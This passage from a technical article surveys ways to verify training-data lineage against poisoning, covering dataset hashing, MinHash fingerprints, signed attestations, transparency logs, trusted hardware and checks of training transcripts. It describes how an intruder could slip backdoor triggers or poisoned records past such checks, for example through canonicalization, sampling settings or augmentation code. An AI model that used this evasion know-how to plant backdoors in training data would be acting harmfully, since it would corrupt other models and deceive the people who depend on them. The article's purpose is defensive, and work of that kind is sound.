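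To avoid rehashing unchanged files, DVC also stores each file's timestamp and inode, the file system's internal number for the file. An intruder who edits a file in place and resets the timestamp might therefore escape a routine check. For data that stays in Amazon's S3 storage, DVC relies on an ETag, a label the storage server assigns, which isn't always a hash of the contents.

lakeFS adds Git-like commits to cloud storage and identifies each commit by a digest of its contents. It sorts the files by path, divides the list into ranges, and hashes each range. A "meta-range" then lists all the ranges, which makes a Merkle tree with two layers. Changing one file produces a new hash for its range and for the meta-range, while the other ranges stay the same. lakeFS can therefore compare two commits in time proportional to their differences. It expects a commit to reuse at least 99 per cent of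 the previous commit's blocks, assuming 20 commits a day.

However, a lakeFS commit contains a list of path names and storage locations with some metadata, while the data remains in cloud storage. lakeFS never modifies a stored file, but someone with the storage key could overwrite one directly. The commit ID would stay the same because the list wouldn't have changed. To detect the edit, a program would have to read the file and compare its checksum with the recorded one. In lakeFS's example, the checksum of an empty file is the MD5 hash of empty input, so this comparison may have the same weakness as DVC's.

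Hugging Face stores public datasets in Git repositories, where a commit's ID is a hash that depends on every file in that version. For large files, Git stores only a small pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash. A full commit ID specifies a dataset's exact contents, but by default the download software uses the "main" branch, which points to the owner's latest upload.

Delta Lake, the table format that Databricks uses by default, records each new version of a table in a numbered log entry. The entry lists the data files added or removed, with their paths, sizes and modification times, and often statistics such as the row count and the smallest and largest values. None of these is a hash of the contents. Delta Lake also has a "version checksum" file, but it contains totals such as the number of files and their combined size. If an intruder overwrites a data file directly and flips 300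 labels, the row count stays the same, and the smallest and largest labels are still 0 and 1. Compression might change the file's size by a few bytes, but that would reveal the tampering only if a program checked the size.

Delta Lake has an optional change feed that can record the values before and after each update made through Delta Lake itself. The feed would list the 300 flipped labels if the person flipped them that way. Apache Iceberg, a similar table format, gives each version a snapshot ID, which is also just a number.

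| Tool | What identifies a version | Does the identifier depend on the data's contents? |
|---|---|---|
| DVC | Hash of a file, or of a list of files and hashes | Yes for local files, but only through MD5 |
| lakeFS | Digest of the commit | Indirectly, through the recorded identity of each file |
| Hugging Face | Git commit ID | Yes, if the user asks for a particular commit |
| Delta Lake | Version number | No |
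| Apache Iceberg | Snapshot ID | No |

A company that uses Delta Lake or Iceberg can still compute its own hashes and store them next to the version number. It can then use the version number to find the old data and the hash to check whether that data has changed.

Outsiders may have no way to make this check. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) notes that lakeFS suits a company's own pipelines but does not help downstream users verify a dataset's origin. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that DVC and MLflow support lineage tracking without enforcing verifiable trust across the pipeline. Both papers propose adding digital signatures so that users can tell who vouched for a hash.

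### What a mismatch leaves open

A hash mismatch shows that the contents differ from the recorded version, but not who changed them, when or why. The router company would get the same kind of alarm whether an intruder replaced a support number, an engineer corrected a misspelt product name, or a converter changed the line endings.

A hash mismatch also doesn't show how much changed. A good hash function gives similar files completely different hashes, so removing a comma can change the hash as much as rewriting the document. Otherwise, an attacker could adjust a file step by step until its hash came close to the right one. But this also means the company can't rank alarms by comparing hashes. A Merkle tree helps the company find which records changed and how many. Three hundred altered labels in one product category look more suspicious than one, but somebody still has to read the records.

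In Atlas, a framework for recording how a model was made, programs check each dataset or model against a "golden value", the hash of a version known to be good. Every legitimate edit changes the hash, so someone has to approve a new golden value each time. This is manageable for a fine-tuning dataset that the company revises once a month, but harder for the 20,000 help documents, which editors change every day. Mismatches with last week's hashes are normal for these documents, so the company needs to look for changed hashes that don't match any approved edit.

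Safronov and colleagues present hash comparison as a way to check training data for poisoning. It can detect poison added after the company records the hash, but not poison that was already in the data. Safronov and colleagues also warn that "trusted" in their framework does not necessarily mean secure.

### Harmless differences and canonical forms

Many mismatches come from changes in how a program writes the data. Saving the label file with Windows line endings adds one byte to each row and changes the hash, although every label is the same. A newer version of a compression library can also change the hash. A program may write the fields of a record in a different order, or store "é" as a single character where another program uses an "e" followed by an accent. Reordering the records also changes the hash if the hashing function does not sort them first, as with Solar Forecast Arbiter's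 *solarforecastarbiter.utils.sha256_pandas_object_hash*, which hashes tables.

The usual remedy is to hash a canonical form, a standard version of the data that comes out the same however a program happened to store it. For the fine-tuning records, the company might use these rules:

1. Put the fields of each record in a fixed order: ticket number, question, answer, label.
2. Convert the text to one character encoding, with one way of writing accented letters and line endings.
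3. Write the length of each field before its contents.
4. Sort the records by ticket number, then build the Merkle tree.

Including each field's length in the string to be hashed prevents two different records from producing the same string. Without the lengths, a question ending in "router" and an answer starting with "reset" would join into "routerreset", and moving "reset" from the answer to the question would not change the hash.

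Hangar, a version-control system for numerical data, similarly hashes the contents of an array when a user adds it. Two image files in different lossless formats should therefore get the same hash if they decode to the same pixels. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, changes the pixels, so the hash changes too. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when images look similar, are commonly used in that case, particularly for images from the web.

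An attacker can exploit any difference that the canonical form removes. If the rules delete extra spaces, a backdoor triggered by a double space leaves the hash unchanged. If they convert everything to lower case, an attacker can use unusual capitals as the trigger. Sorting the records hides changes in their order, which can affect what a model learns because training adjusts the weights step by step.

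A reasonable rule is to ignore only the differences that the training program removes. If that program deletes trailing spaces before the model receives the text, a change in trailing spaces cannot affect the model. The company can also store one hash of the raw file and another of the canonical form. If only the raw hash changes, the cause is probably formatting, and an engineer can look at it later. If both change, something the model would learn from has changed. The company should also record which version of the canonicalization rules it used, since changing them can alter every canonical hash.

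### Estimating overlap with Datasig

An exact hash shows only whether two datasets are identical. Sometimes a company wants to know how much two datasets have in common, for instance when a supplier describes a dataset as last year's with minor updates. *Datasig*, which the security company Trail of Bits released in May 2025, estimates this overlap without access to the original data.

Datasig hashes each data point, such as an image or a text, and treats the dataset as a set of these hashes. It then computes a fingerprint with MinHash, a technique that Made of Bugs' *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash* describes for finding nearly identical documents. MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B, which is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

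J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

To build the fingerprint, a program applies another hash function to every item and keeps only the smallest result. If it applies the same function to a second dataset, the probability that the two smallest results match is J, because every item in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the results match when that item belongs to both datasets. The program repeats this with 400 different functions and uses the share of matches to estimate J.

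Trail of Bits reports an error margin as small as 5 per cent with 400 hashes. In theory, the standard error with that many hashes is at most 2.5 percentage points, so most estimates should fall within 5 points of the true value, but some may not. Trail of Bits tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Comparing the training set with half of itself gave a similarity of 52.5 per cent instead of 50, and comparing the merged training and test sets with the test set gave 13 per cent instead of about 14.3. The other two comparisons, between identical sets and between sets with nothing in common, were exactly right. Four comparisons on one simple dataset are limited evidence, although the errors are about the size expected from theory. Trail of Bits' *Dataset fingerprinting*, the page for the software's February 2026 release, still describes it as a proof of concept.

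Even an accurate estimate of overlap can't rule out a small number of altered records. Suppose someone rewrites 250 of the company's 1,048,576 records. The old and new datasets share 1,048,326 records, and together they contain 1,048,826 distinct ones, so

J = 1,048,326 / 1,048,826 ≈ 0.99952

The true similarity is 99.95 per cent, which is too close to 100 for a method with a margin of error of several points to distinguish. The probability that all 400 values match, making the fingerprints identical and the estimate 100 per cent, is 0.99952^400, or about 83 per cent. A single differing value would prove that the datasets are not the same, but at least one value differs only about 17 per cent of the time. To have a 99 per cent chance of at least one difference, the company would need about 9,700 hash functions. A Merkle root would change if someone had rewritten even a single record.

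These figures assume that the attacker chooses records without looking at the fingerprint. At most 400 records determine the fingerprint, one for each function, and two organisations must use the same functions to compare fingerprints. An attacker who knows the functions can find those records and leave them alone. If he rewrites 250 of the others and checks that none of the new versions produces a smaller value, the fingerprint will stay the same. Because Datasig treats the dataset as a set, repeating a poisoned record a thousand times would not change the fingerprint either, even though the model would see that record a thousand times more often during training.

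Searching for known malicious records has a similar problem. Trail of Bits suggests using fingerprints to detect when a model might have been trained on compromised data. If the company's dataset contained all 250 records of a known malicious collection, the two would be only 0.024 per cent similar, and there would be about a 91 per cent chance that the similarity estimated from their fingerprints was zero. Comparing the hashes of individual records would find all 250 if nobody had altered them, but it requires access to the full list of hashes.

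## Protecting the lineage record from falsification

A stored hash exposes a change to the data only if nobody has also altered the hash. Suppose one administrator at the router company manages both the storage and the lineage database. On Tuesday he flips 300 labels, hashes the altered file, and writes the new hash over the one that Monday's cleaning job recorded. On Wednesday the fine-tuning script compares the file's hash with the recorded one, and they match. A Merkle tree wouldn't expose the change either, because he could rebuild the tree and replace the stored root.

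Common lineage tools do not block this route. OpenLineage and Apache Atlas depend on the catalogue being trustworthy, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records for AI agents. Spoczynski and colleagues similarly criticise experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases, whose metadata typically comes with no proof of who wrote it.

The third condition for an all-clear is that nobody can rewrite the record unnoticed. An administrator can always overwrite his own database, so the protections make overwriting visible to someone he doesn't control. The company still has to trust somebody, and who that is depends on the protection.

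### Signed entries

The cleaning job can sign its lineage entry with a secret key. This makes the entry an attestation, a signed statement of which inputs a step took and which outputs it produced. If the administrator replaces the hash in the entry, the signature no longer matches, and he can't make a new one without the job's key.

He can still delete Monday's entry, or restore last month's label file along with last month's entry, which has a valid signature. A script that checks only the signature and the hash would accept this old pair.

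If the signing key is stored in a file on a server that the administrator manages, he can copy it and sign whatever he likes. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by issuing credentials tied to an identity, such as an email address or an automated workflow, so that nobody has to store a permanent key. The company then has to trust whoever controls that identity.

### Hash chains

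Each new entry in the lineage log can include the hash of the entry before it, which exposes changes and deletions. If an administrator changes entry 4,200, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4,201. If the administrator deletes entry 4,200, entry 4,201 still contains the hash of the missing entry.

If the entries in a hash chain are unsigned, an attacker who alters entry 4,200 of 5,000 can repair the chain by recalculating the 800 entries that follow, which takes a fraction of a second. Repair is harder if several jobs sign the entries, because the attacker would need all their keys. But he can still delete entry 4,200 and everything after it. The first 4,199 entries form a valid chain by themselves, so only someone who has kept a copy of the latest hash can tell that the rest is missing.

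The company could therefore email the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. That 32-byte hash commits the company to all 5,000 entries. But to check a later version of the log, the auditor has to obtain every entry added since and recompute the links.

### Transparency logs

This check takes much less work with a transparency log. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, and the operator signs the root each time the log grows. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log, and it needs at most 13 hashes in a log of 5,000 entries. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains all the entries of an older version in the same order, with new entries added only at the end.

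Suppose the log has four entries on Monday, and the auditor saves its root, R4. By Wednesday it has seven entries. If S is the hash covering entries five to seven, the new root is

R7 = H(0x01 ‖ R4 ‖ S)

The operator sends S to the auditor, who combines it with the saved R4 and compares the result with the published R7. If the administrator had changed any of the first four entries, their combined hash would no longer be R4, and he couldn't feasibly find a value of S that produced R7 when combined with R4. Other log sizes require more hashes, but the number grows only with the height of the tree.

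Programmers already rely on such logs. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the log for the Go programming language, which holds the hashes of all Go modules (packages of reusable code). A programmer who downloads a module can check it against the log instead of trusting that the first download was genuine. Sigstore's log, Rekor, does something similar for signatures, and its entries can identify the automated workflow that started the signing and that workflow's code repository.

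An intruder could avoid the log, so the fine-tuning script should refuse any dataset that has no valid entry. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues give the same advice in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2026), the standard for a general kind of transparency log known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). They tell users not to accept a statement unless they can find a receipt for it from a log they trust. A receipt is a signed inclusion proof, which a user can verify without contacting the log.

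The log's operator can still cheat by keeping two versions, giving the auditor the one with Monday's genuine hash and the fine-tuning script the one with the forged hash. Each version stays consistent with its own earlier entries, so checking either one alone would not reveal the forgery. Birkholz and colleagues call this "equivocation".

### Outside witnesses

The auditor and the script would find the discrepancy if they compared roots. Witnesses make this comparison routinely. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last root it approved, requests a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. The fine-tuning script accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

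The number of signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting versions, so if the script requires k signatures from n witnesses, the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses willing to sign both to get both accepted. With five witnesses, requiring three signatures means that one dishonest witness can be enough. Requiring four raises that number to three, but the log then stops working if two witnesses are offline.

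Rekor's second version had no built-in witnessing when it became generally available. In its announcement, *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore promised to add it soon, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists integrated witnessing among the version's properties. A company with its own log can start more simply by sending each night's root to its auditor and a business partner.

Witnesses check only that the log has grown properly. They would sign a root covering a false hash as readily as any other.

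### Trusted execution environments

The administrator could also falsify the entry when the job creates it. He could modify the cleaning program so that it flips 300 labels, hashes the result and signs that hash with the proper key. The log would then preserve the false record unchanged.

A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor, makes it much harder for an administrator to falsify lineage entries. The processor hashes the code of the program running there and signs the hash. A verifier compares this hash with that of the approved cleaning program, and a modified program produces a different hash. The key that signs the lineage entries can also stay inside the environment, where the administrator can't read it.

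The company now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the program. Atlas, the Intel Labs framework that Spoczynski and colleagues describe, doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The environment also can't detect changes made to the ticket export before the program read it, so the entry could accurately record the hash of an altered file.

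The slowdown seems bearable. Spoczynski and colleagues cite an earlier test in which running Llama 2, a Meta language model, in two of Intel's environments added less than 10 per cent overhead.

### Atlas

Atlas combines signatures, chained records, a transparency log and trusted hardware. Spoczynski and colleagues designed it for models that several organisations build together. They treat three groups as possible attackers: the cloud platforms that run the pipelines, the hubs that distribute datasets and models, and the producers, who may misstate what went into a model.

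Each platform runs a program called an attestation client beside its pipeline. For the router company's data, the process would be as follows:

1. The client hashes the ticket export that goes into the cleaning job and the 1,048,576 records that come out. Atlas' term for these hashes is artifact measurements.
2. The job runs inside a trusted execution environment. When it finishes, the client collects details of the system and the operations, adds the hashes, and signs everything with a key generated in the environment. This is the transformation attestation.
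3. When the fine-tuning run takes in the cleaned records, the client verifies them and puts the hash of the cleaning job's attestation into the fine-tuning run's own attestation. These links form a provenance chain from the finished model back to the tickets.
4. The client sends the attestations to a transparency log built on Rekor. The log also holds the golden values, or approved hashes, for datasets, models and system components.

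The log is an append-only Merkle tree. Atlas can give each pipeline its own tree and include the root of one pipeline's tree in the next, so a verifier doesn't have to search a single huge tree.

Each time a pipeline takes in a dataset or model, the verification service checks it in three stages. It first checks that the expected parties signed the metadata and that the hash matches the golden value. It then uses the hardware-backed attestations to check that the recorded system and operations were the expected ones. Finally, it follows the provenance chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires. The administrator's altered label file should fail at the first stage and his modified cleaning program at the second. If someone had skipped the cleaning job, the third stage should reveal the missing step in the chain.

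The researchers built a prototype on Kubeflow and Intel's TDX environment and tested it in two case studies. In the first, they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and tracked it through to deployment. In the second, they fine-tuned the BGE reranker, which sorts retrieved passages by relevance. They used two base models with about two billion weights each, and each training record combined a query with a relevant and an irrelevant text.

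Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time in every test, mostly from producing the records. A ten-hour run would take less than 48 minutes longer. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half.

Spoczynski and colleagues call these performance results preliminary and plan more extensive tests. Both case studies used models that are small by current standards, and the team leaves coordinating trusted environments across many machines to future work. They also mention the difficulty of supporting graphics processors, which do most large-scale training. They based their security analysis on Atlas's design rather than on attempts to tamper with the two pipelines, so the case studies show that Atlas can run with moderate overhead, but not how well it withstands an attack.

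Atlas also assumes that log operators, verifiers and model users are honest. It relies on the operators to keep the golden values accurate, so an operator who replaced one could get the altered label file through the first stage. Outside witnesses would let a company rely less on this assumption. For ease of implementation, the prototype runs the verification system inside the attestation client's software, so the case studies didn't test verification by an independent party.

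### Dataset manifests in C2PA and VAMP

Atlas writes its records in the format of C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The standard attaches a digitally signed manifest to a media file. The manifest contains the file's hash and statements about the file's origin and edits.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to do the same for training data. A dataset in a single file needs one manifest with one hash. For a dataset of many files, a top-level manifest lists each file as an "ingredient", and an image among them may have its own manifest. Most datasets are text or binary files with no place for a manifest, so the publisher can store the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file that gives the dataset's address.

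A "collection data hash" is a list of file addresses with their hashes. C2PA recommends separate lists for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, because an attacker can also do damage by moving records between them. For a fine-tuned model, the manifest has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset.

The choice of hash function still matters because SHA-1 and MD5 are vulnerable to deliberate collisions, yet one example in the guidance specifies SHA-1 for a model file. A sidecar is also easy to lose or remove, and without it a signed dataset looks unsigned, so the router company would have to reject datasets that arrive without a manifest.

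Many of these ideas appeared earlier in VAMP, a Microsoft proposal by Stokes, England and Kane in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021). They adapted it from a system they had helped build for detecting altered media. A VAMP manifest contains hashes of the data and labels, and the dataset's creator signs it with the same general kind of certificate that websites use. "Transformation manifests" point back to the manifests of the sources. For example, a fine-tuned model's manifest points to its base model's manifest.

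VAMP can also store a hash for each minibatch, the small group of records that a training program processes at one time. The program can then check the data as it reads it, instead of only once at the beginning. With 64 records per minibatch, the router company's dataset would need 16,384 hashes, or about half a megabyte. However, engineers usually try several minibatch sizes, and each size needs its own set of hashes.

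VAMP adds a ledger to the signatures. Stokes and colleagues point out that a signature's date comes either from the signer's clock, which an attacker may have set, or from a timestamp service that users have to trust. A ledger preserves the order in which people published their manifests, so the administrator couldn't present Tuesday's file as Monday's.

Stokes and colleagues present VAMP as an alternative to statistical detectors of poisoned data, which raise false alarms and miss some attacks. Comparing hashes avoids such statistical errors. But hashes can't reveal poison that was in the data from the start, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that authenticating a system's data, software and model with hashes assures its integrity.

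### Signing standards and their status in 2026

Four other projects provide standards or tools for signed records. They differ mainly in what people or programs sign.

| Project | What they sign | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Metadata about each step of a pipeline | Whether the expected parties carried out the expected steps in the right order |
| SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) | A description of how a system built one product, including its parameters and dependencies | How the product came about, with levels for how far to trust the description |
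| SCITT | Any statement about a product | Who made the statement, and whether a log registered it |
| Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | The files of a finished model | Whether the files are authentic and unaltered |

For the router company, in-toto comes closest to signed data lineage. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a training run produces an in-toto statement containing the dataset's version or hash, the rules for sampling from it, and details of the code and settings. Sigstore signs the statement, which also includes the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to a different model.

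In-toto and SLSA remain current reference points. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (October 2026) models its signed evidence on them and on Sigstore. SLSA comes from conventional software, but Spoczynski and colleagues reported in 2025 that some developers had begun to use it for fine-tuning. They described Model Signing as a useful component that must be combined with other tools, since a signature on the finished model gives no information about the training data.

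SCITT has changed the most. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published the architecture as a Proposed Standard. According to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, by late November a document on how programs should communicate with these logs was awaiting publication, and a receipt format was due for a decision on 17 December. The page also lists 39 related documents, nearly all individual proposals the working group hasn't adopted. About half concern AI, mainly the actions of AI agents, and none of the titles mentions training data.

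Sigstore is moving from the first version of Rekor to the second. The two run side by side, and the project will give a year's notice before it closes the old log to new entries. The new version starts a fresh log each year and accepts only two types of entry, so software built on the old one, such as Atlas' modified log, may need changes. It also doesn't store attestations, so users have to keep them alongside their files. If the router company's administrator deleted the only copy of Monday's attestation, the log would prove that someone had signed it, but nobody could use the log to restore its contents.

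### Blockchains and ordinary logs

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend according to shared rules. As long as enough of them follow those rules, no single operator can rewrite the history or keep two versions of it. Several research systems use blockchains for lineage. HvCoSS, one of the systems covered in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, hashes the parts of a dataset, the preprocessing scripts, the settings and the model weights into a Merkle structure, and records only the root on a ledger.

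*Attestream* (2026) records transactions between a data supplier and its customers. The supplier registers a dataset's hash before any delivery. When a customer downloads a copy, both sides sign a record of the download, and a program on the blockchain checks the customer's signature before accepting the record. If the customer then trains a model, it registers the model's hash with links to the delivery and to the previous version of the model. Neither side could later pass off a different file as the one delivered.

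A blockchain can prevent conflicting histories among companies that don't trust each other, whereas a witnessed log makes them detectable and hard to get accepted. However, many computers have to process each blockchain entry. Public blockchains also usually charge fees and let anyone see when a company updates its data.

The router company would gain little from a blockchain for its own records. If it ran all the computers, the administrator could rewrite every copy, so the protection would again depend on outsiders. An ordinary log with a few outside witnesses provides that protection at a lower cost. A blockchain makes more sense for the company's dealings with data suppliers, if they can't agree on anyone to run a log. Even then, recording one root a day would be enough to make later changes to that day's entries detectable. There is little evidence for either choice in machine learning,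 since the review found few studies that demonstrated long-term use in production.

### Stolen and misused keys

All of these systems accept a false statement signed with the right key. Someone who steals the data-cleaning job's credentials can register a hash of poisoned data, and the log will protect that entry from tampering just as it protects the genuine ones.

A log does make the theft easier to discover, because every logged signature the thief makes with the key leaves an entry he can't remove. Trail of Bits has worked on rekor-monitor, a program that monitors Rekor and alerts people when someone uses their identity unexpectedly. If the cleaning job normally signs one entry a night, a second entry on Tuesday afternoon should trigger an alert. Trail of Bits also warns that much of the benefit disappears if nobody monitors the entries. The monitor also wouldn't catch a thief who submitted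 his own entry in place of the nightly one, because the log would still show one entry at the usual time.

After a signing key is stolen, the company has to decide which signatures it can still trust. The order of entries in the log helps, because those from before the theft should be genuine. If the stolen key belongs to the log, the SCITT standard allows the operator to go back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. Both remedies require knowing when the theft happened. A thief who waits three months before using a key may lead the company to trust entries it should reject.

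An insider who misuses her own key is harder to detect because the signature looks normal. Separation of duties also helps here if a second person has to sign each change.

### Deleting personal data

The training records come from support tickets, so they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. A customer may have the right to have this data deleted, but nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log without breaking the proofs.

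The usual solution is to log only hashes and keep the data where the company can delete it. Birkholz and colleagues allow logs to keep a hash instead of the full statement. The company should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, as in the Merkle tree of training records, and delete that number along with the record so that no one can use the hash to confirm a guess about what the record contained.

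The other 1,048,575 records remain verifiable because the company can keep the deleted record's hash in the Merkle tree. But nobody can inspect the deleted record. An insider could exploit this by using a false privacy request to remove poisoned records. Each deletion therefore needs its own signed entry recording who approved it and which position in the tree it affected.

Log entries can also contain personal data about the people who sign them. For example, Sigstore's instructions show a user verifying a signature against the signer's email address. A company can use role names such as "labeller 17" and keep the list of real names elsewhere, but once it deletes that list, it can no longer tell who made a change. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even when entries contain only hashes, an observer might work out the order in which a company built and signed its products. Whether a leftover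 hash counts as personal data is a legal question that better cryptography can't fully settle.

### Signed statements that are false

A signed and logged statement can still be false. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by mistake, and that registration proves only that the issuer produced them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) also warns against treating SLSA or in-toto records as automatic proof that a system is safe or that a person had the authority to act.

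Defenders of transparency logs reply that a lie becomes riskier when the liar can't withdraw it. If a supplier signs a statement that people reviewed every record, and a customer later finds 300 that nobody had read, the supplier can't deny making the claim. Other organisations can also register statements that contradict it. That risk may deter a supplier with a reputation to lose, but probably not an intruder using someone else's name. In either case, the model may have learned from the bad records before anyone discovers the lie.

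Trusted hardware can support the claim that a particular program read a file with a particular hash, because the processor can measure the program and the program can compute the hash. It can't show that the labels are correct, because that depends on what the customers meant and what the contractors understood.

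## Linking recorded data to the model trained on it

The fourth condition for an all-clear is that the system used the same data the company checked. Even if a dataset is clean, signed and registered in a witnessed log, the model may have been trained on something else. This condition is hard to establish for training because the finished model consists of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which records produced them.

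### Between the check and the training step

At 9:00 on Wednesday, the fine-tuning script hashes the label file and finds that the hash matches Monday's entry. At 9:05, the script opens the file again and training starts. If an intruder replaces the file in those five minutes, the model is trained on the intruder's version, but the log still shows a successful check. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in software that screens training data for poison, because an attacker can break into the server after the screening but before the training.

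For a small file, the script can ensure that the recorded hash matches the training data by reading the file once, hashing the bytes in memory and training on those same bytes. Larger training programs have more steps between the stored file and the model.

The data loader, which reads records from storage and groups them into batches, usually keeps reading throughout the run. If the run lasts two days, the loader reads some records nearly two days after the check. Converting records into tokens, the numbers that stand for words or parts of words in a language model, also takes time, so loaders often cache the tokens and reuse them in the next run. If someone alters the cached tokens, the label file still matches its hash, but the loader reads the altered tokens without opening that file.

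Sampling determines how often each record reaches the model. An attacker could change one setting, without changing the data, so that the sampler draws 300 chosen records 100 times as often as the others. Those records would make up 0.03 per cent of the dataset but 2.8 per cent of what the model trains on. Augmentation creates new records from old ones, for instance by rewording each customer's question in five ways. The rewordings may exist only while the program runs, in which case no stored hash covers them. An attacker who alters the rewording code could use it to insert a backdoor trigger.

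The company should therefore record the sampling settings, the random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices) and hashes of the loading and augmentation code. Someone could then regenerate the batches and compare them with hashes the program took just before each batch reached the model. Microsoft's VAMP proposal, which hashes each minibatch, comes close to this.

These records help a company catch an intruder. They are less useful to a customer who distrusts the company, because the company's own software writes them and could log one dataset while training on another.

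### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software used to build an AI system. The idea spread from manufacturing to ordinary software, where companies use such lists to find which of their products contain a flawed component. The router company's list would include the base model, the fine-tuning dataset, the training script and the finished weights, each with a version and a hash.

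CycloneDX and SPDX are two widely used formats that originally described software. CycloneDX describes a dataset as a component of type "data", with hashes and links to other documents. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has a dataset profile, including fields for how the data was collected and preprocessed, its known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

Safronov and colleagues, who propose the rival format TAIBOM, argue that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX handles changing datasets well. They say SPDX has no structured support for dataset versions. CycloneDX, they say, can list revisions as separate components but has no systematic way to show their order in time or link them to a particular model. They also say that neither format can detect tampering with a dataset.

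That last criticism is overstated, because the same paper acknowledges that both formats can store hashes, and anyone with the file can recompute its hash. The criticism of SPDX also seems to apply more to older releases than to version 3.0. Safronov and colleagues describe datasets in SPDX as generic files or packages, but version 3.0 has a separate class for datasets and a relationship for recording that a model was trained on one. These features answer part of the complaint about linking data to models, but they don't help with poisoning, because a supplier who fills in the fields may not know about the poison or may choose not to mention it.

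TAIBOM adds signatures and a fixed structure. A "DataPack" groups the training datasets, a "TrainedSystem" links the DataPack to the training code, and the resulting "Weights" point back to both. Safronov and colleagues say these links ensure "verifiable dataset usage", but a user can verify only that someone signed a statement about usage. If the router company trained on an altered cache and then listed the clean label file, every hash and signature in the list would still be valid.

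For petabyte-scale datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of only a sample of the data blocks. With a 1 per cent sample, an attacker who changed only one block would go undetected 99 times out of 100. Signing a Merkle root avoids this, although a program still has to read all the data once.

### Checking a training transcript

A trainer can support the list with evidence from the training run. Large runs save checkpoints, copies of the weights taken at regular intervals. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses the term "training transcript" for the settings, the sequence of training data and the checkpoints. Repeating the whole run to verify a transcript would take as much computation as the original training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore combines several tests that need less computation.

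One test repeats a single segment of the run. The verifier loads checkpoint W₁, trains on the records that supposedly came next, and compares the resulting weights, Ŵ₂, with the checkpoint W₂ that the trainer reported. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the verifier calculates

error = ‖Ŵ₂ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ₂ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)

and accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen threshold. The formula divides the distance between the two results by the average distance the weights moved during the segment.

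Because this test requires training, the verifier can afford it for only a few segments. A cheaper one relies on memorisation. A model tends to predict a record unusually well just after training on it, and Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(record, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on this record

where the loss is higher when the model predicts worse. For an honest transcript, M should jump at the checkpoint that follows the record's segment. If the trainer invented that checkpoint, the jump is missing.

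A trainer might also construct a false dataset that leads to the real weights, by adjusting or reordering innocent records so that each training step pushes the weights the right way. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(record 1) ‖ H(record 2) ‖ … ‖ H(record n) ‖ r)

Here r is a number the trainer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the records. If the trainer changes one bit of one record to steer the training, the whole order changes, and the other adjusted records no longer appear at the intended points in training. In a fine-tuning run, the starting weights come from the base model, so the seed determines only the order.

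Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints from the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1 billion weights. If the verifier checks 1 per cent of the data, the new tests take 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training run, not counting any retraining of segments. The tests detected a transcript that joined two separate runs and another that had invented checkpoints between real ones.

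Undeclared data is harder to find because a verifier can't measure memorisation of records she doesn't have. When the researchers secretly added programming code equal to 5 per cent of one segment, the memorisation test did not detect it. However, the weights moved further than usual during that segment, and repeating the training for that segment confirmed the discrepancy.

A segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the addition was roughly 25 million. If the router company hid 300 poisoned records of 200 tokens each, they would total 60,000 tokens, about 1/400 of that. Choi and colleagues say that their method does not address such small additions and cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. A trainer might also hide a larger addition by temporarily lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A verifier who saw no jump and retrained 3 of 18 segments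 at random would have a one-in-six chance of picking the one with the added data.

The tests don't apply to reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. They also require the trainer to show the verifier the data, weights and code. The router company's customers might object, since the records come from their support tickets.

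### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, an October 2025 proposal, applies this to training. Its proof states that certain public starting weights, a committed dataset and declared settings produced the released model. For the router company, it would work as follows:

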